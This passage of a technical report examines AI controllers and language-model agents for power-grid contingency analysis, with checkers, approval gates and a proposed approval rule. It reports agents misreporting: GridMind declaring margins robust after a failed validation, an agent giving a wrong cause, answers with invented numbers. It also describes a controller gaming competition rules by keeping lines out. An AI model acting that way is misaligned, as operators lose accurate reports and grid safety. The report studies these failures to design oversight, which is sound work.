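| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Network, with its action simulated once | 98.95% | 89.6% | 0.011 s |
| The same, with greedy search during overloads | 99.85% | 93.8% | 0.033 s |
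| The same, with N-1 search during overloads | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.093 s |

The N-1 check makes almost no difference without outages, but with them the greedy agent fails on 18% of days and the N-1 agent on fewer than 8%. During an outage the N-1 agent hands control to the greedy agent, so its advantage must come from the state it left the grid in before the outage.

The network alone is about 8,000 times faster than the N-1 agent, but it fails on almost 14% of days with outages, sometimes because of a single bad action. Simulating its chosen action once, and doing nothing if the action would cause or worsen an overload, prevents about a quarter of these failures. The network also outputs only an action, so an auditor cannot inspect the flows after each contingency.

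The best hybrid outperforms the N-1 agent in a fiftieth of the time, which surprised de Jong and colleagues. They suspect that the network tends to choose actions the experts chose often, and that these actions work in many grid states, but they did not test this.

Even the N-1 agent does not enforce the N-1 criterion. It takes the least bad action, which may still leave the grid one failure away from an overload. Its list omits the lines whose loss would make this grid almost impossible to run, the ones an operator would worry about most. It also does nothing until a line reaches 97% of its limit. In the triangle network with the local generator at 30 MW, the busiest line is at 80%, so this agent would not act, even though losing that line would overload the detour by 20%.

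### The cost of checking

An agent that applies the N-1 test while searching for an action has to simulate every contingency for every candidate action. With 1,000 candidates and 200 contingencies, that makes 200,000 simulations, which would take 200 seconds at one millisecond each and just fit into a five-minute step. At 15 milliseconds each, roughly what the conventional AC solver needed on the 2,869-bus grid, the same simulations would take 50 minutes. The 2023 competition grid allowed about 75,000 substation rearrangements. Testing each one against the loss of each of the grid's 186 lines would take almost four hours, even at one millisecond per simulation.

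An approval rule needs far less computation, because the checker tests only the action that the agent proposes. Checking that action against the 200 contingencies takes 0.2 seconds, or three seconds with the slower solver. If the checker rejects the action, the agent can propose another, and ten attempts would take only half a minute even with the slower solver.

The agent can also search in two stages. It might simulate all 1,000 candidates on the intact grid, keep the best 20, and run the 200 contingencies only for those. That takes 5,000 simulations instead of 200,000. The first stage may discard the action that would have been best after a failure, but the checker must still approve any action the agent proposes. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a neural network in the first stage to predict the risk of overload after each action.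 More specialised methods still performed better on the 118-bus grid.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 competition with a controller with no learned decision rule. It finds candidate actions with the linear distribution factors and optimisation, then simulates each one ten minutes ahead with the full AC equations. It completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. They had also tried learned components in earlier versions but found no measurable benefit, and one learned policy performed worse after training than before. They note that this result applies only to the models they tested.

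These simulations leave out unannounced outages. An N-1 check, which would test the chosen action against the loss of each of the 186 lines in turn, would add less than three seconds even with the slower solver, well within the five-minute step.

On the small grid, learning combined with search works well. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained an agent that looks several actions ahead. It kept the grid running for an average of 98.4% of a 28-day run, against 92% for the best agent without this search and 10.5% for doing nothing. The agent did worse when limited in advance to 82 actions selected with the N-1 criterion than with all 203 distinct actions, perhaps because the smaller set lacked some actions needed under extreme congestion. A fixed list of approved actions can thus be too strict in an emergency, which is a reason to test each action in the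 grid's current state.

### Neural networks in place of the power-flow calculation

Another way to save time is to let a neural network predict the flows, but for contingency analysis it has to be accurate on grids with a missing component. Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, tested five models trained only on intact grids. With one line disconnected, the mean squared error of the predicted currents was 8 to 70 times as high. On the 118-bus grid, the error of the model that had been the most accurate rose from 0.113 to 7.897.

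Because these errors are squared, the typical error grew about three- to eightfold. If a model's error is normally 2% of a line's limit, an eightfold increase would raise it to 16%. A line predicted to be at 95% of its limit after a failure could then actually be at 111%.

Training on outages greatly reduced the largest model's error. The error fell to 0.078 when one training case in ten had a line missing, compared with an earlier 1.467 on the 14-bus grid. The exact gain is uncertain because Dogoulis and colleagues describe the test data for this experiment in two incompatible ways.

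These results are now mainly a warning against training on intact grids alone. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) provides 859,800 solved cases with up to two components missing, including some at the edge of voltage collapse. Models trained on its single outages also get better at double outages. *SafePowerGraph* (Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that building the physical equations into the training reduces violations of those equations by up to a factor of ten when a line is out. In its tests, changes in energy prices caused more trouble than outages.

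The models are still weak on grids they have not seen in training. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026), Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues trained models on grids with up to 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced the error by up to 55%, but the models remained less accurate than those trained on the large grid. Training with extra random outages helped one model but could make the other two worse. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) reports that even the simple DC approximation can be more accurate than a neural network on unseen grids.

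Some studies measure cost instead of error. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) had a model trained only on intact grids choose generator outputs for grids with one outage. The cost of those outputs was within 3% of the optimum on two data sets, but 6.9% off for the 118-bus grid in a third. As with Giraud's neural network, a near-optimal cost does not show that the flows stay within their limits.

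A neural network is useful for sorting candidates, where an error only wastes time or money. The checker should still solve the AC power flow equations before it approves anything. Operators keep adding lines and power stations, so they would have to retest the neural network after each change.

### Safety layers and false measurements

Jin's (2025) survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, describes two common designs for making a learned controller safe. A safety layer tests or corrects each action before the controller carries it out. In a simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over when the learned one approaches a dangerous state. The safety layer corresponds to the checker in an approval rule, and the trusted controller corresponds to the fallback.

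Some of the "safe" reinforcement learning methods in Jin's survey only keep the expected total of violations below a threshold, so individual actions can still breach the limits. This may be acceptable for battery wear, but it is too weak for the N-1 criterion, because a single breach can lead to a wider failure if the wrong line fails at that moment.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a safety layer that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would overload a line, the agent does nothing instead. After a forced line outage on the 14-bus grid, an agent without the layer lasted 50 of 200 steps on average, and one with it lasted 158. An agent that had the same layer and chose among a few simple switching actions lasted all 200.

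With the safety layer alone, peak loading still averaged 114% of the limit, although the layer vetoed about 24 actions per run. Doing nothing after the outage was itself unsafe, and a veto could not fix that. The layer also doesn't simulate further failures, so it would approve the cut to 30 MW in the triangle network. The evidence is thin because the runs cover less than 17 hours of grid time, the paper still contains drafting notes, and on a larger grid the agent without a safety layer survived every run too.

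A controller can also receive wrong data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, altered the measurements an agent received on the 14-bus grid without changing the grid itself. With random errors, such as missing values, the agent usually survived more than 90% as long as with correct data. When a second learned agent, trained to cause the most harm, introduced the errors, the first agent survived less than 30% as long.

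Some of those harmful errors were crude, such as replacing a reading with zero or a very large number, and a state estimator's bad-data check might catch them. A checker that uses its own measurements could also refuse the resulting actions, but one that shares the agent's data may approve them. Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set thresholds for certifying an agent as safe, and say that decision-makers should help choose them.

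### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification replaces test cases with a mathematical proof. For example, an engineer could try to prove that a neural network never opens line B while line A is above 95% of its limit, whatever the other readings are. Such a proof would establish a property of the whole controller, which approving actions one at a time cannot do.

Neural networks are difficult to verify because there are so many cases to check. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron is either active or inactive for a given input, so a network with 100 neurons has up to $2^{100}$ patterns of activity, about $10^{30}$. Verification software can exclude many patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, by Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, describes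 verifying a network repeatedly during training as impractical and adds that people have to write each property by hand.

Even a successful proof covers only the neural network. Whether opening line B is safe depends on the resulting power flows, so a proof of N-1 security would also have to include the power-flow equations for every contingency.

Marzari and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation and improves training, but does not prove that the controller is safe. It records the states in which the controller acted unsafely and restarts some training runs from those states. On a grid with six substations, the resulting controllers received more reward and overloaded lines less often.

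### Work with system operators

System operators take part in much of this research. Artelys is developing a tool with the grid operator TenneT that suggests grid layouts for the next day, and TenneT's staff decide whether to use them. Artelys thinks the interface between people and software is probably the most important obstacle to using such tools in real control rooms. RWTH Aachen's *Paper on AI in low-voltage grids accepted at SEST 2026* (2026) announces a study with the energy company E.ON on how robust a learned controller for local networks is to uncertainty. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for grids that several learned controllers run together. None of these projects shows how a learned controller performs when it switches a real transmission grid without a person's approval.

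### What approving single actions leaves open

Approving an action does not certify the controller that proposed it. De Jong's network ran the grid well on most days but still lost some days through one bad choice. If a checker blocks harmful actions, nobody has to trust the controller to avoid them, but the checker cannot make the controller propose a good action during an overload.

Someone therefore has to test separately whether the controller acts when it should. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test the controller itself against the contingency list. They remove one to five lines from a 14-bus grid, let the controller respond to further attacks, and measure how long the grid survives. Their controller scored 95 after one initial failure and 99 after five, while a grid without a controller scored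 70 and 1. Oddly, the controller did better after more failures, so these results need replicating, but the method could complement the approval of single actions.

Tests also cover few of the states a grid can be in. If a controller completed all 208 test weeks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/208 per week, or one blackout every 70 weeks, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate below one in 50 years, it would have to complete about 7,800 weeks without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but the result would hold only if the simulated weeks resemble real ones. Small samples have already led to one poor design choice. The 2026 entry adopted a new setting because it scored 16.5 points higher on ten scenarios, but it scored 4.2 points lower in the final phase.

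Each action in a series can pass the N-1 test and the series can still end in a state where no action passes. Suppose the local generator in the triangle network can produce at most 50 MW, and a battery next to it can supply 10 MW for two hours. Demand is 150 MW now and will be 160 MW this evening. The agent discharges the battery in the afternoon and lowers the generator to 40 MW to save fuel. Every step passes because bus 1 sends only 100 MW. In the evening the battery is empty and bus 1 has to send 110 MW, so losing line 1-3 would overload the detour. The agent could not have recharged the battery in between, because meeting demand took the full output of the generator and all of the imports.

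The Spanish blackout is evidence that human operators can use up a margin in this way. The evidence is weaker for automatic controllers. In local tests of the 2026 entry, some runs failed because the generators could not deliver the requested changes. At the end of those runs, the generators had a median of 79 MW of room to reduce their output, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. Peak line loading showed no such difference. However, a feature that protected the room to reduce output had no clear effect on the number of completed runs. The remedy is to check an action against the forecast for the coming hours as well as the present state, but this multiplies the number of simulations and depends on the forecast's accuracy.

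An optimiser may also move the grid towards states that the test does not cover. The 2026 entry was designed to do this. Under the competition's rules, the opponent cancels an attack if one of the lines it can attack in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line out of service in each region whenever the load allowed. Over 764 runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed runs from 679 to 706. On a real grid, taking lines out of service does not prevent storms, and it leaves less redundancy for the next failure.

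In this case people found the gap and reported it openly. These experiments do not show that a learned controller would find such a gap by itself, though this is plausible because training rewards whatever raises the score. A checker with a complete list of single-line losses would give no credit for avoiding attacks. It would treat the three open lines as missing, simulate the loss of each remaining line, and reject the plan to open them if any of those losses caused an overload. This check would not help with failures missing from the list. For future competitions, Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose an opponent that adapts its timing and targets to cause as much damage as possible.

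## Language-model agents that run contingency analysis

A language-model agent takes a request in plain English, splits it into steps, and calls ordinary grid software to carry them out, so it can run a contingency analysis with the same solvers that engineers use. A learned controller for a simulated grid, by contrast, turns measurements directly into a switching action.

### A language model around ordinary solvers

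*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. The language model interprets the request, chooses which program to call, and explains the result. A trusted program, such as a power-flow solver, does the arithmetic. A verification step then tests whether the result satisfies physical and operating limits, and whether every number in the agent's answer matches the program's output. If a test fails, the agent must try again or report the failure, and must not supply a number of its own.

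Language models need a solver because they are poor at calculating power flows on their own. Rojas and colleagues gave three models from 2026 the data for a 118-bus grid and asked for the flows without a solver. The average error per line was between 54 and 99 MW, too large for any useful comparison with a line's limit. With a solver, the error was under 0.003 MW because the language model only had to pass the numbers on.

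The tutorial also separates tools that read or calculate from tools that change something, for example by sending a control command. It recommends simulation, rule checks or human approval before an agent may change anything. Existing agents are often less strict. Rojas and colleagues compare eight earlier systems, none of which combines a separate final check with a requirement to report failure.

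### GridMind: six models and one solver

*GridMind*, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, divides the work among several agents. A planner assigns each request to a specialist. One specialist looks for the cheapest generator outputs that keep the intact grid within its limits. Another runs the contingency analysis by solving a full AC power flow for the loss of each line and transformer. The agents share results in a fixed format, along with a log of every change to the grid model, so each can check whether an earlier solution is still current.

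The language model uses its own judgement at the end, when it ranks the outages. It might rank an outage that causes three overloads above one that causes a single marginal overload. Argonne's researchers asked six language models for the five most critical outages on the 118-bus grid. Five models listed the same outages and reported a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed one different outage and reported 165%. The runs took between 25 and 93 seconds.

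The six models reported different maximums. The same outages run through the same solver would give the same maximum, so at least one model ran a different analysis or misreported its result. The study had no reference solution to show which results were correct, although an ordinary script could have produced one for the overloads.

A log published with the paper covers 186 outages on the same grid and lists 665 voltage violations but no overloads, which is hard to reconcile with the 137%. The busiest line in the intact grid carried 4% of its limit, so the grid model probably contained placeholder ratings. The solved grid also had 374 MW (9%) less generation than demand, when generation should equal demand plus losses. Under GridMind's design, a mismatch above 0.0001 per unit, or 0.01 MW on this grid's usual base, should trigger a new attempt. In the log, the validation software scored the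 solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent mentioned the mismatch and advised the user to look into it, but still ran the whole contingency analysis and called the thermal margins robust.

At that point, a checker for an AI agent's actions should have returned "no valid check" rather than a score or a warning, because either of those leaves the agent free to continue.

Agents can also differ in what counts as a pass. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) presents an unrelated system with almost the same name, which checks whether a new power station or large customer can connect to a grid. By default, its N-1 stage fails a project only if the project causes new failures. Suppose the loss of one line would already push another to 115% of its rating, above the emergency limit of 110%. A project that raised this to 130% would still pass unless the user had switched on a stricter option. An approval should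 therefore record which version of the test the action passed.

### A repair by GridDebugAgent

Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent, an agent that repairs a grid after a failure. In their example, a user asks it to disconnect the line between buses 2 and 3 and report any problems. The agent saves a copy of the grid model, opens the line, runs a power flow, and compares the voltages with a permitted range of 95% to 105% of nominal. It finds bus 5 at 107% and bus 7 at 109%.

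The agent lowers the voltage setpoints of two generators to 105%, runs the power flow again, and finds no violations left. It then tells the user that it has repaired the network.

The agent also told the user that the outage caused the high voltages, which is probably wrong. Elsewhere in the tutorial, the intact 14-bus grid has exactly the same voltages at the same two buses. The agent never ran a power flow before opening the line, so it could not have made this comparison. The solver confirmed that the violations were gone, but nothing tested the agent's explanation of their cause. The agent also stopped without simulating the next failure, so it had shown that the grid was within its limits but not that the grid met the N-1 criterion.

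In a broader test, Rojas and colleagues prepared 13 scenarios on each of three grids, including overloads, line outages, and cases where the power flow initially had no solution. They compared the agent with the same kind of language model working alone. They counted a repair as full if the power flow had a solution and no violations remained.

| Grid | Full repairs, model alone | Full repairs, model with solver | Violations, model alone | Violations, model with solver |
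|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 → 36 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 → 122 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 → 317 | 321 → 162 |
| Total | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 | 497 → 475 | 497 → 237 |

The comparison exaggerates how much the solver helped. The model alone could propose only one action and never saw its effect, whereas GridDebugAgent had up to 50 rounds, so some of the gain must come from the extra attempts. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

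Even with the solver, the agent left more than half of the scenarios unrepaired. It did worse as the grids grew, and a real transmission grid has thousands of buses. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest grid to 42.5 on the largest, where the agent often ran out of rounds. The researchers counted repairs by running the solver on the final grid, so an agent could not improve its result by falsely claiming success.

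### PowerAgentBench-SS: scoring by recomputation

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of scoring into a benchmark. The agent receives the grid data, a set of tools, and a budget. After the agent submits its report, separate software recomputes the physical state of the grid and compares it with the report.

The benchmark has two levels of task. At the first level, the agent works through a published list of single contingencies, finds the violations, chooses corrective steps within fixed bounds, and simulates the result. At the second level, it searches for dangerous combinations of outages on a budget too small to simulate them all. Mylonas and colleagues have so far published results only for a pilot of the second level that used pairs of outages.

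The pilot uses a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers, which form $46 \times 45/2 = 1{,}035$ pairs. An agent may simulate 80 of these pairs and must submit the 20 it considers most severe. Severity is the sum of overloads beyond the emergency limits, plus a penalty if the grid splits. The calculation uses the linear DC model, so it ignores voltage. Each agent worked on eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

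Two of the tools quickly rank pairs of lines. One ranks pairs higher if their lines carry a lot of power in the intact grid, and the other uses line outage distribution factors to estimate the flows after the outages. Neither ranking counts as evidence. Only the *validate* tool runs the proper calculation, and each pair it simulates uses one unit of the budget. The agent can also change generator outputs to make the grid safer. It ends the task by calling *submit*.

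The hidden evaluator then simulates all 1,035 pairs to find the 20 worst. It gives credit for a pair only if the agent submitted it and the log shows that the agent had simulated it. If the agent changed any generator outputs, the evaluator applies those changes and recomputes the severity of the 20 worst pairs. An agent that does not call *submit* gets no credit for its report.

| Method | Pairs simulated, of 80 | Worst 20 pairs found and submitted | Severity of the worst pair found, relative to the true worst |
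|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: most heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 90% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 93% |
| Command-R 35B | 19 | 1.9% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28 | 1.3% | 83% |

GPT-5.5, the best language model, found six of the 20 worst pairs on average, while a simple rule found more than ten. It could have matched the rule by calling the ranking tool for heavily loaded lines and simulating the first 80 pairs. Its results varied widely between the eight versions of the grid. Qwen3.5 did no better than chance. It appears to have simulated the top pairs in the other ranking. That ranking was a poor guide here, perhaps because distribution factors cannot describe an outage that splits the grid.

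Command-R and Mistral-Nemo failed for different reasons. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but called *submit* in only one of the eight runs. Mistral-Nemo always submitted, but stopped after using about a third of its budget and repeatedly requested simulations it had already run.

None of the four models tried to repair the grid, so the violations did not change. The pilot therefore shows only how well language models search for dangerous outages. A scripted method that did change generator outputs reduced the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by only 7.7%.

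The published results also don't show how often an agent reports success when the recomputation finds a violation. The benchmark defines a "false-safe rate", the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's evidence-backed report, but the results give no values for it. The rate would not be very informative in the pilot anyway, because the evaluator counts the worst 5% of pairs (52) as dangerous and the agent may submit only 20. Even a perfect agent would miss 32, a false-safe rate of 62%. A better measure would be how often the agent answers wrongly when asked whether the grid is secure after its repair.

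The benchmark's design includes approval gates, but the pilot did not use them. In a supervised mode, selected actions can require a person's approval, and the log stores the decision. Nobody has yet published results for this mode.

An N-1 check on this grid needs no search because all 46 single outages fit within the budget of 80, so the poor search results matter less for an approval rule than they might seem. They are still a good reason not to let a language model choose which cases to test. In this pilot, a fixed ranking that engineers can inspect would have been the better choice for lists too long to run in full.

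### Who runs the check

GridMind and GridDebugAgent check their own work. The agent decides when to call the solver, which cases to run, and when the result is good enough. The solver's numbers may be right, but the agent can still stop early, as Mistral-Nemo did, or continue after a failed validation, as GridMind did. Self-checking can still work well when the agent consistently uses a good checker. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, found that agents required to use a checker committed no fewer violations than agents merely offered one, and that the checker had missed nearly all the remaining violations.

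In *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), the agent has no access to the grid's controls. It sends each proposed action to independent software, which tests the action on a model of the grid and releases it only if the modeled grid stays connected and flows, generators and disconnected demand stay within limits. Otherwise the software blocks the action, and a person or another controller receives the list of violated limits.

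Rafy tested the checker on a 14-bus grid with 500 proposals from a random source, 421 of which were unsafe. The checker released none of the unsafe proposals and blocked none of the safe ones. It took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

This result shows only that the software does what its rules require, as Rafy points out, because the same model decided which actions counted as unsafe. He therefore repeated the test with errors in the model:

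| Error in the checker's model | Unsafe actions released |
|---|---|
| Demand at each bus wrong by up to 20% | 5.6% |
| True line ratings 5% lower than in the model | 10.2% |
| True line ratings 10% lower | 16.9% |
| True line ratings 20% lower | 30.1% |

Errors in ratings can exceed 20%. In Ohio in 2003, one line touched a tree at 44% of its emergency rating. A checker can guard against such errors by using limits below the official ones, but it will then reject some safe actions. Using a different language model would not change these figures, because the error is in the checker.

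TwinGridShield, like the safety layer that Malik tested, does not simulate further failures after the action. An independent checker enforces the N-1 criterion only if someone has written the contingency list into it.

The third arrangement leaves the decision to a person. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room prototype built on a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model can call nine tools, three of which need the operator's approval. When the model proposes one of these three, the software suspends the call and issues a single-use token, which is valid only for that tool with those exact settings and expires after five minutes by default. The operator has to confirm in a separate prompt, so nothing typed into the chat can count as approval.

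In 1,416 runs with four language models, no call that needed approval went ahead without it. The models included Mistral-Nemo and an older version of Qwen, so the gate held even for models of modest ability. When the researchers removed the layer that enforces the rules, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead without approval, so the surrounding software, not the language model, had been blocking unapproved calls.

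The layer also copies every number in the answer's results directly from the solver's output. Without it, only 39% of the answers contained numbers that the solver's output supported. An operator who sees an invented line loading cannot make a sound approval decision.

These runs test whether the software waits for a person's approval, but not whether the person decides well. The three tools that require approval simulate a line outage or start a forecast, so a wrong approval would not have damaged a grid. The approval token is tied to the tool and its settings but not to the state of the grid. For a switching command, the token would also have to expire when the grid changes, like any other approval.

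These arrangements can be combined. The agent can test proposed actions with the solver as often as needed, an independent checker can reject any that fail, and a person can decide on the rest. The person can then leave overloads to the software, which is better at spotting them, and concentrate on what the solver's model leaves out, such as a maintenance crew on the line.

### Use in control rooms by late 2026

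None of the agents in these experiments has switched equipment on a real transmission grid. Argonne's researchers call GridMind an early prototype and ran it on standard test grids. GridDebugAgent and the agents in PowerAgentBench-SS also ran only on test grids. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control among the tasks that remain open.

The Greek prototype comes closest to control-room use because it is built into an operator's dashboard and uses measurements of demand and generation. But its grid model has only 35 buses, and none of its nine tools can send a command to a switch or a power station. The researchers tested it on a workstation with prepared requests, not during an operator's shift.

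The AI software at ERCOT and the tool that Artelys is developing with TenneT likewise only make suggestions to staff. None of these published examples involves an agent that changes a transmission grid without a person's approval, though public information about control rooms is scarce and an operator could be testing more than it has announced. The agents can already prepare a study, run it, and suggest a remedy. The only evidence so far on agents that issue commands comes from simulations, and the best-performing checker in those simulations did not include the N-1 test.

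## An approval rule for an AI agent, written out and tested

Nobody appears to have published a rule that tests an AI agent's actions against both equipment failures and failures of the agent, but most of the parts needed for one exist. Rafy's checker tests individual commands without considering a further failure. NERC's review of Remedial Action Schemes covers faults in the controller but doesn't test individual commands.

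*Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel, 2016) comes closest to combining the two. It plans the corrective steps an operator would take after each contingency, and for each step it also considers the case in which the step fails completely and every generator stays at its earlier output. It weighs these cases by probability and cost, whereas an approval rule can require the grid to survive each of them.

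### The rule

The checker approves a command if the grid would stay within its limits:

- after the command alone
- after the command and any single failure on the contingency list
- after the command and any single failure on a second list, which covers the agent.

In symbols, let $x$ be the present state of the grid, $u$ the command, $\mathcal{C}$ the contingency list and $\mathcal{A}$ the list of agent failures. Write $x_u$ for the state after the command, and $x_{u,c}$ or $x_{u,a}$ for the state after the command and one failure. The checker approves $u$ if

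$$x_u \in S, \qquad x_{u,c} \in E \;\text{ for all } c \in \mathcal{C}, \qquad x_{u,a} \in E \;\text{ for all } a \in \mathcal{A}.$$

$S$ is the set of states within normal limits. $E$ is the set of states within emergency limits from which the fallback or a person can return the system to normal limits in time. Recovery that relies on the agent doesn't count, because the agent itself may have failed.

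The list of agent failures has five entries:

- *Stopping.* The agent sends nothing more, including any later step that its plan depends on.
- *Repeating.* The agent sends the same command again, perhaps because it received no confirmation.
- *Acting late.* The command takes effect after the grid has changed.
- *Acting on stale data.* The agent chooses a command that would have suited an earlier state.
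- *Sending the worst command.* The agent sends the most harmful command within its authority.

An agent's authority is the range of commands that a separate limiting device lets through, regardless of the checker's result. The checker should catch most faulty commands, and the list covers those it misses because its model or data are wrong. If several copies of one AI model control equipment, each entry on the list applies to all of them at once.

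A test based on the worst command doesn't require estimating how likely that command is. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of test for autonomous systems in general. It would judge a system by the worst disturbance within a defined set, because average performance reveals little about rare failures.

An approval covers one command in one state of the system. It lapses if equipment goes in or out of service, if the contingency list or the agent's authority changes, or if demand changes by more than the test allowed for. The device that carries out the command has to check that the approval is still valid at the moment of execution.

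The checker also has to handle proposals one at a time. Suppose one agent asks to cut the local generator in the triangle network from 60 to 50 MW, while another asks to charge a battery at bus 3 with 10 MW. Either command alone raises the power leaving bus 1 to 100 MW and passes the check. Together they raise it to 110 MW, which the detour could not carry if line 1-3 failed.

The checker also has to test every step of a switching sequence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a framework for AI agents in energy systems, warn that a sequence can end in a state that meets the N-1 criterion but break the limits on the way. Suppose line 1-3 is out for maintenance, and the agent wants to bring it back and take out line 1-2 instead. If it closes line 1-3 first, all three lines are briefly in service. If it opens line 1-2 first, bus 3 loses its connection to bus 1 and has 60 MW of generation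 for 150 MW of demand. Both sequences end in the same state, so checking only that state would not detect the shortfall.

If the grid already fails the test, the checker uses the weaker comparison between acting and not acting. Let $V(u)$ be the largest overload in any simulated case after command $u$, and $V(0)$ the largest if the agent does nothing. The checker approves $u$ if $V(u) < V(0)$ and the command causes no new violation. With the local generator at 30 MW and no emergency ratings, losing line 1-3 would overload the detour by 20 MW. Raising the generator to 40 MW halves that overload, so the checker approves the command, although the grid still fails the full test.

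If the checker refuses a command, the current settings stay in force and the operator receives the list of failed cases. If the grid needs adjustment in the meantime, the fallback acts. For the local generator, the fallback could be a fixed controller that holds the output steady and raises it whenever a line exceeds its limit.

### The rule on the three-bus network

Suppose the agent controls the local generator, which produces 60 MW, and proposes cutting its output to 55 MW. Bus 1 would then send 95 MW. If any line failed, the remaining path would carry those 95 MW, and if the local generator failed, line 1-3 would carry exactly 100 MW. The command therefore passes the ordinary N-1 test. The table adds failures of the agent to these contingencies.

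| Agent failure | Local generator | Demand | Sent from bus 1 | Line 1-3 | Detour, if line 1-3 is also out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 MW | 150 MW | 95 MW | 63 MW | 95 MW |
| Stops, and demand rises before anyone takes over | 55 MW | 155 MW | 100 MW | 67 MW | 100 MW |
| Sends "lower by 5 MW" ten times | 10 MW | 150 MW | 140 MW | 93 MW | 140 MW |
| Acts after demand has risen | 55 MW | 165 MW | 110 MW | 73 MW | 110 MW |
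| Relies on an old demand figure of 120 MW | 20 MW | 150 MW | 130 MW | 87 MW | 130 MW |
| Sends the worst command | 0 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW | 150 MW |

With all lines in service, the grid survives every failure on the agent's list, so the checker approves the cut, although the worst command leaves no margin. If demand were 160 MW, zero output would put 107 MW on line 1-3, and the agent could no longer have authority over the generator's full range.

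In this network, testing the worst command also covers repeated, late and stale commands, because each of them leaves the generator between zero and full output. The case where the agent stops sending commands needs its own test, since no limit on commands can make an agent send one. On a large grid, the worst command may be too hard to find, and the other entries are then the minimum to test. Good design can also make some of those entries harmless. For example, "set the output to 55 MW" has the same effect however often the agent sends it.

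### Authority that depends on the state of the grid

If line 1-3 has failed, the detour has to carry everything that bus 1 sends, so the local generator must produce at least 50 MW. The agent may therefore cut the generator's output by at most 10 MW, from 60 MW to 50 MW.

A device that disconnects 50 MW of customers when the generator trips doesn't protect against the agent commanding the generator to produce nothing, because a generator that follows that command has not tripped. The lower limit on the agent's commands has to prevent such a command.

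For demand $D$, the lowest safe output is $D - 150$ MW with all lines in service (or zero, if that is negative) and $D - 100$ MW with any one line out.

| Lines | Demand | Lowest safe output | Largest cut from 60 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 150 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW |
| One out | 150 MW | 50 MW | 10 MW |
| All in service | 160 MW | 10 MW | 50 MW |
| One out | 160 MW | 60 MW | None |

The agent's authority therefore has to shrink as soon as a line fails. A limiter that waits for a message about the failure could miss it, as MISO's software missed two lines that had gone out of service in 2003. Making the tight limit the default is safer. The limiter would allow cuts below 50 MW only while it keeps receiving fresh signals that all three lines are in service.

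Even this limiter depends on the line and the agent not failing together. Suppose line 1-3 trips twice a year for an hour, and the agent sends a dangerous command in one hour out of 1,000. If outages and dangerous commands are independent, they coincide about once in 500 years. But an outage puts the grid into a less familiar state, and neural networks trained on intact grids predicted flows much less accurately when a line was missing. If the agent makes a dangerous error in one outage out of 20, that happens once in ten years.

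In that case, the checker should treat the outage and the agent's error as one event. The grid must then survive zero output with line 1-3 out, but it can't, because the detour would carry 150 MW. The 50 MW limit therefore has to apply even when every line is in service, and the agent can never cut more than 10 MW.

This stricter rule requires the grid to survive every outage combined with every command the agent could send, so every command within the agent's authority must itself pass the N-1 test. The limiter alone then keeps the agent within the N-1 criterion, even if the checker fails.

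In the triangle, the stricter limit doesn't block any useful action, because preventive security already rules out deliberate cuts below 50 MW. It can block useful actions when demand varies, because a limiter that can't measure demand has to use the limit for the day's peak. If the peak is 160 MW, the agent isn't allowed to cut the generator's 60 MW at all.

### Run-time assurance

Aerospace engineers use a similar method, called run-time assurance, for controllers they cannot fully verify. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in engineering, traces to Sha (2001). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a main controller, a simple backup, a monitor that watches for an imminent breach of the safety limits, and a switch that hands control to the backup. In the system that keeps aircraft from flying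 into the ground, for example, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up.

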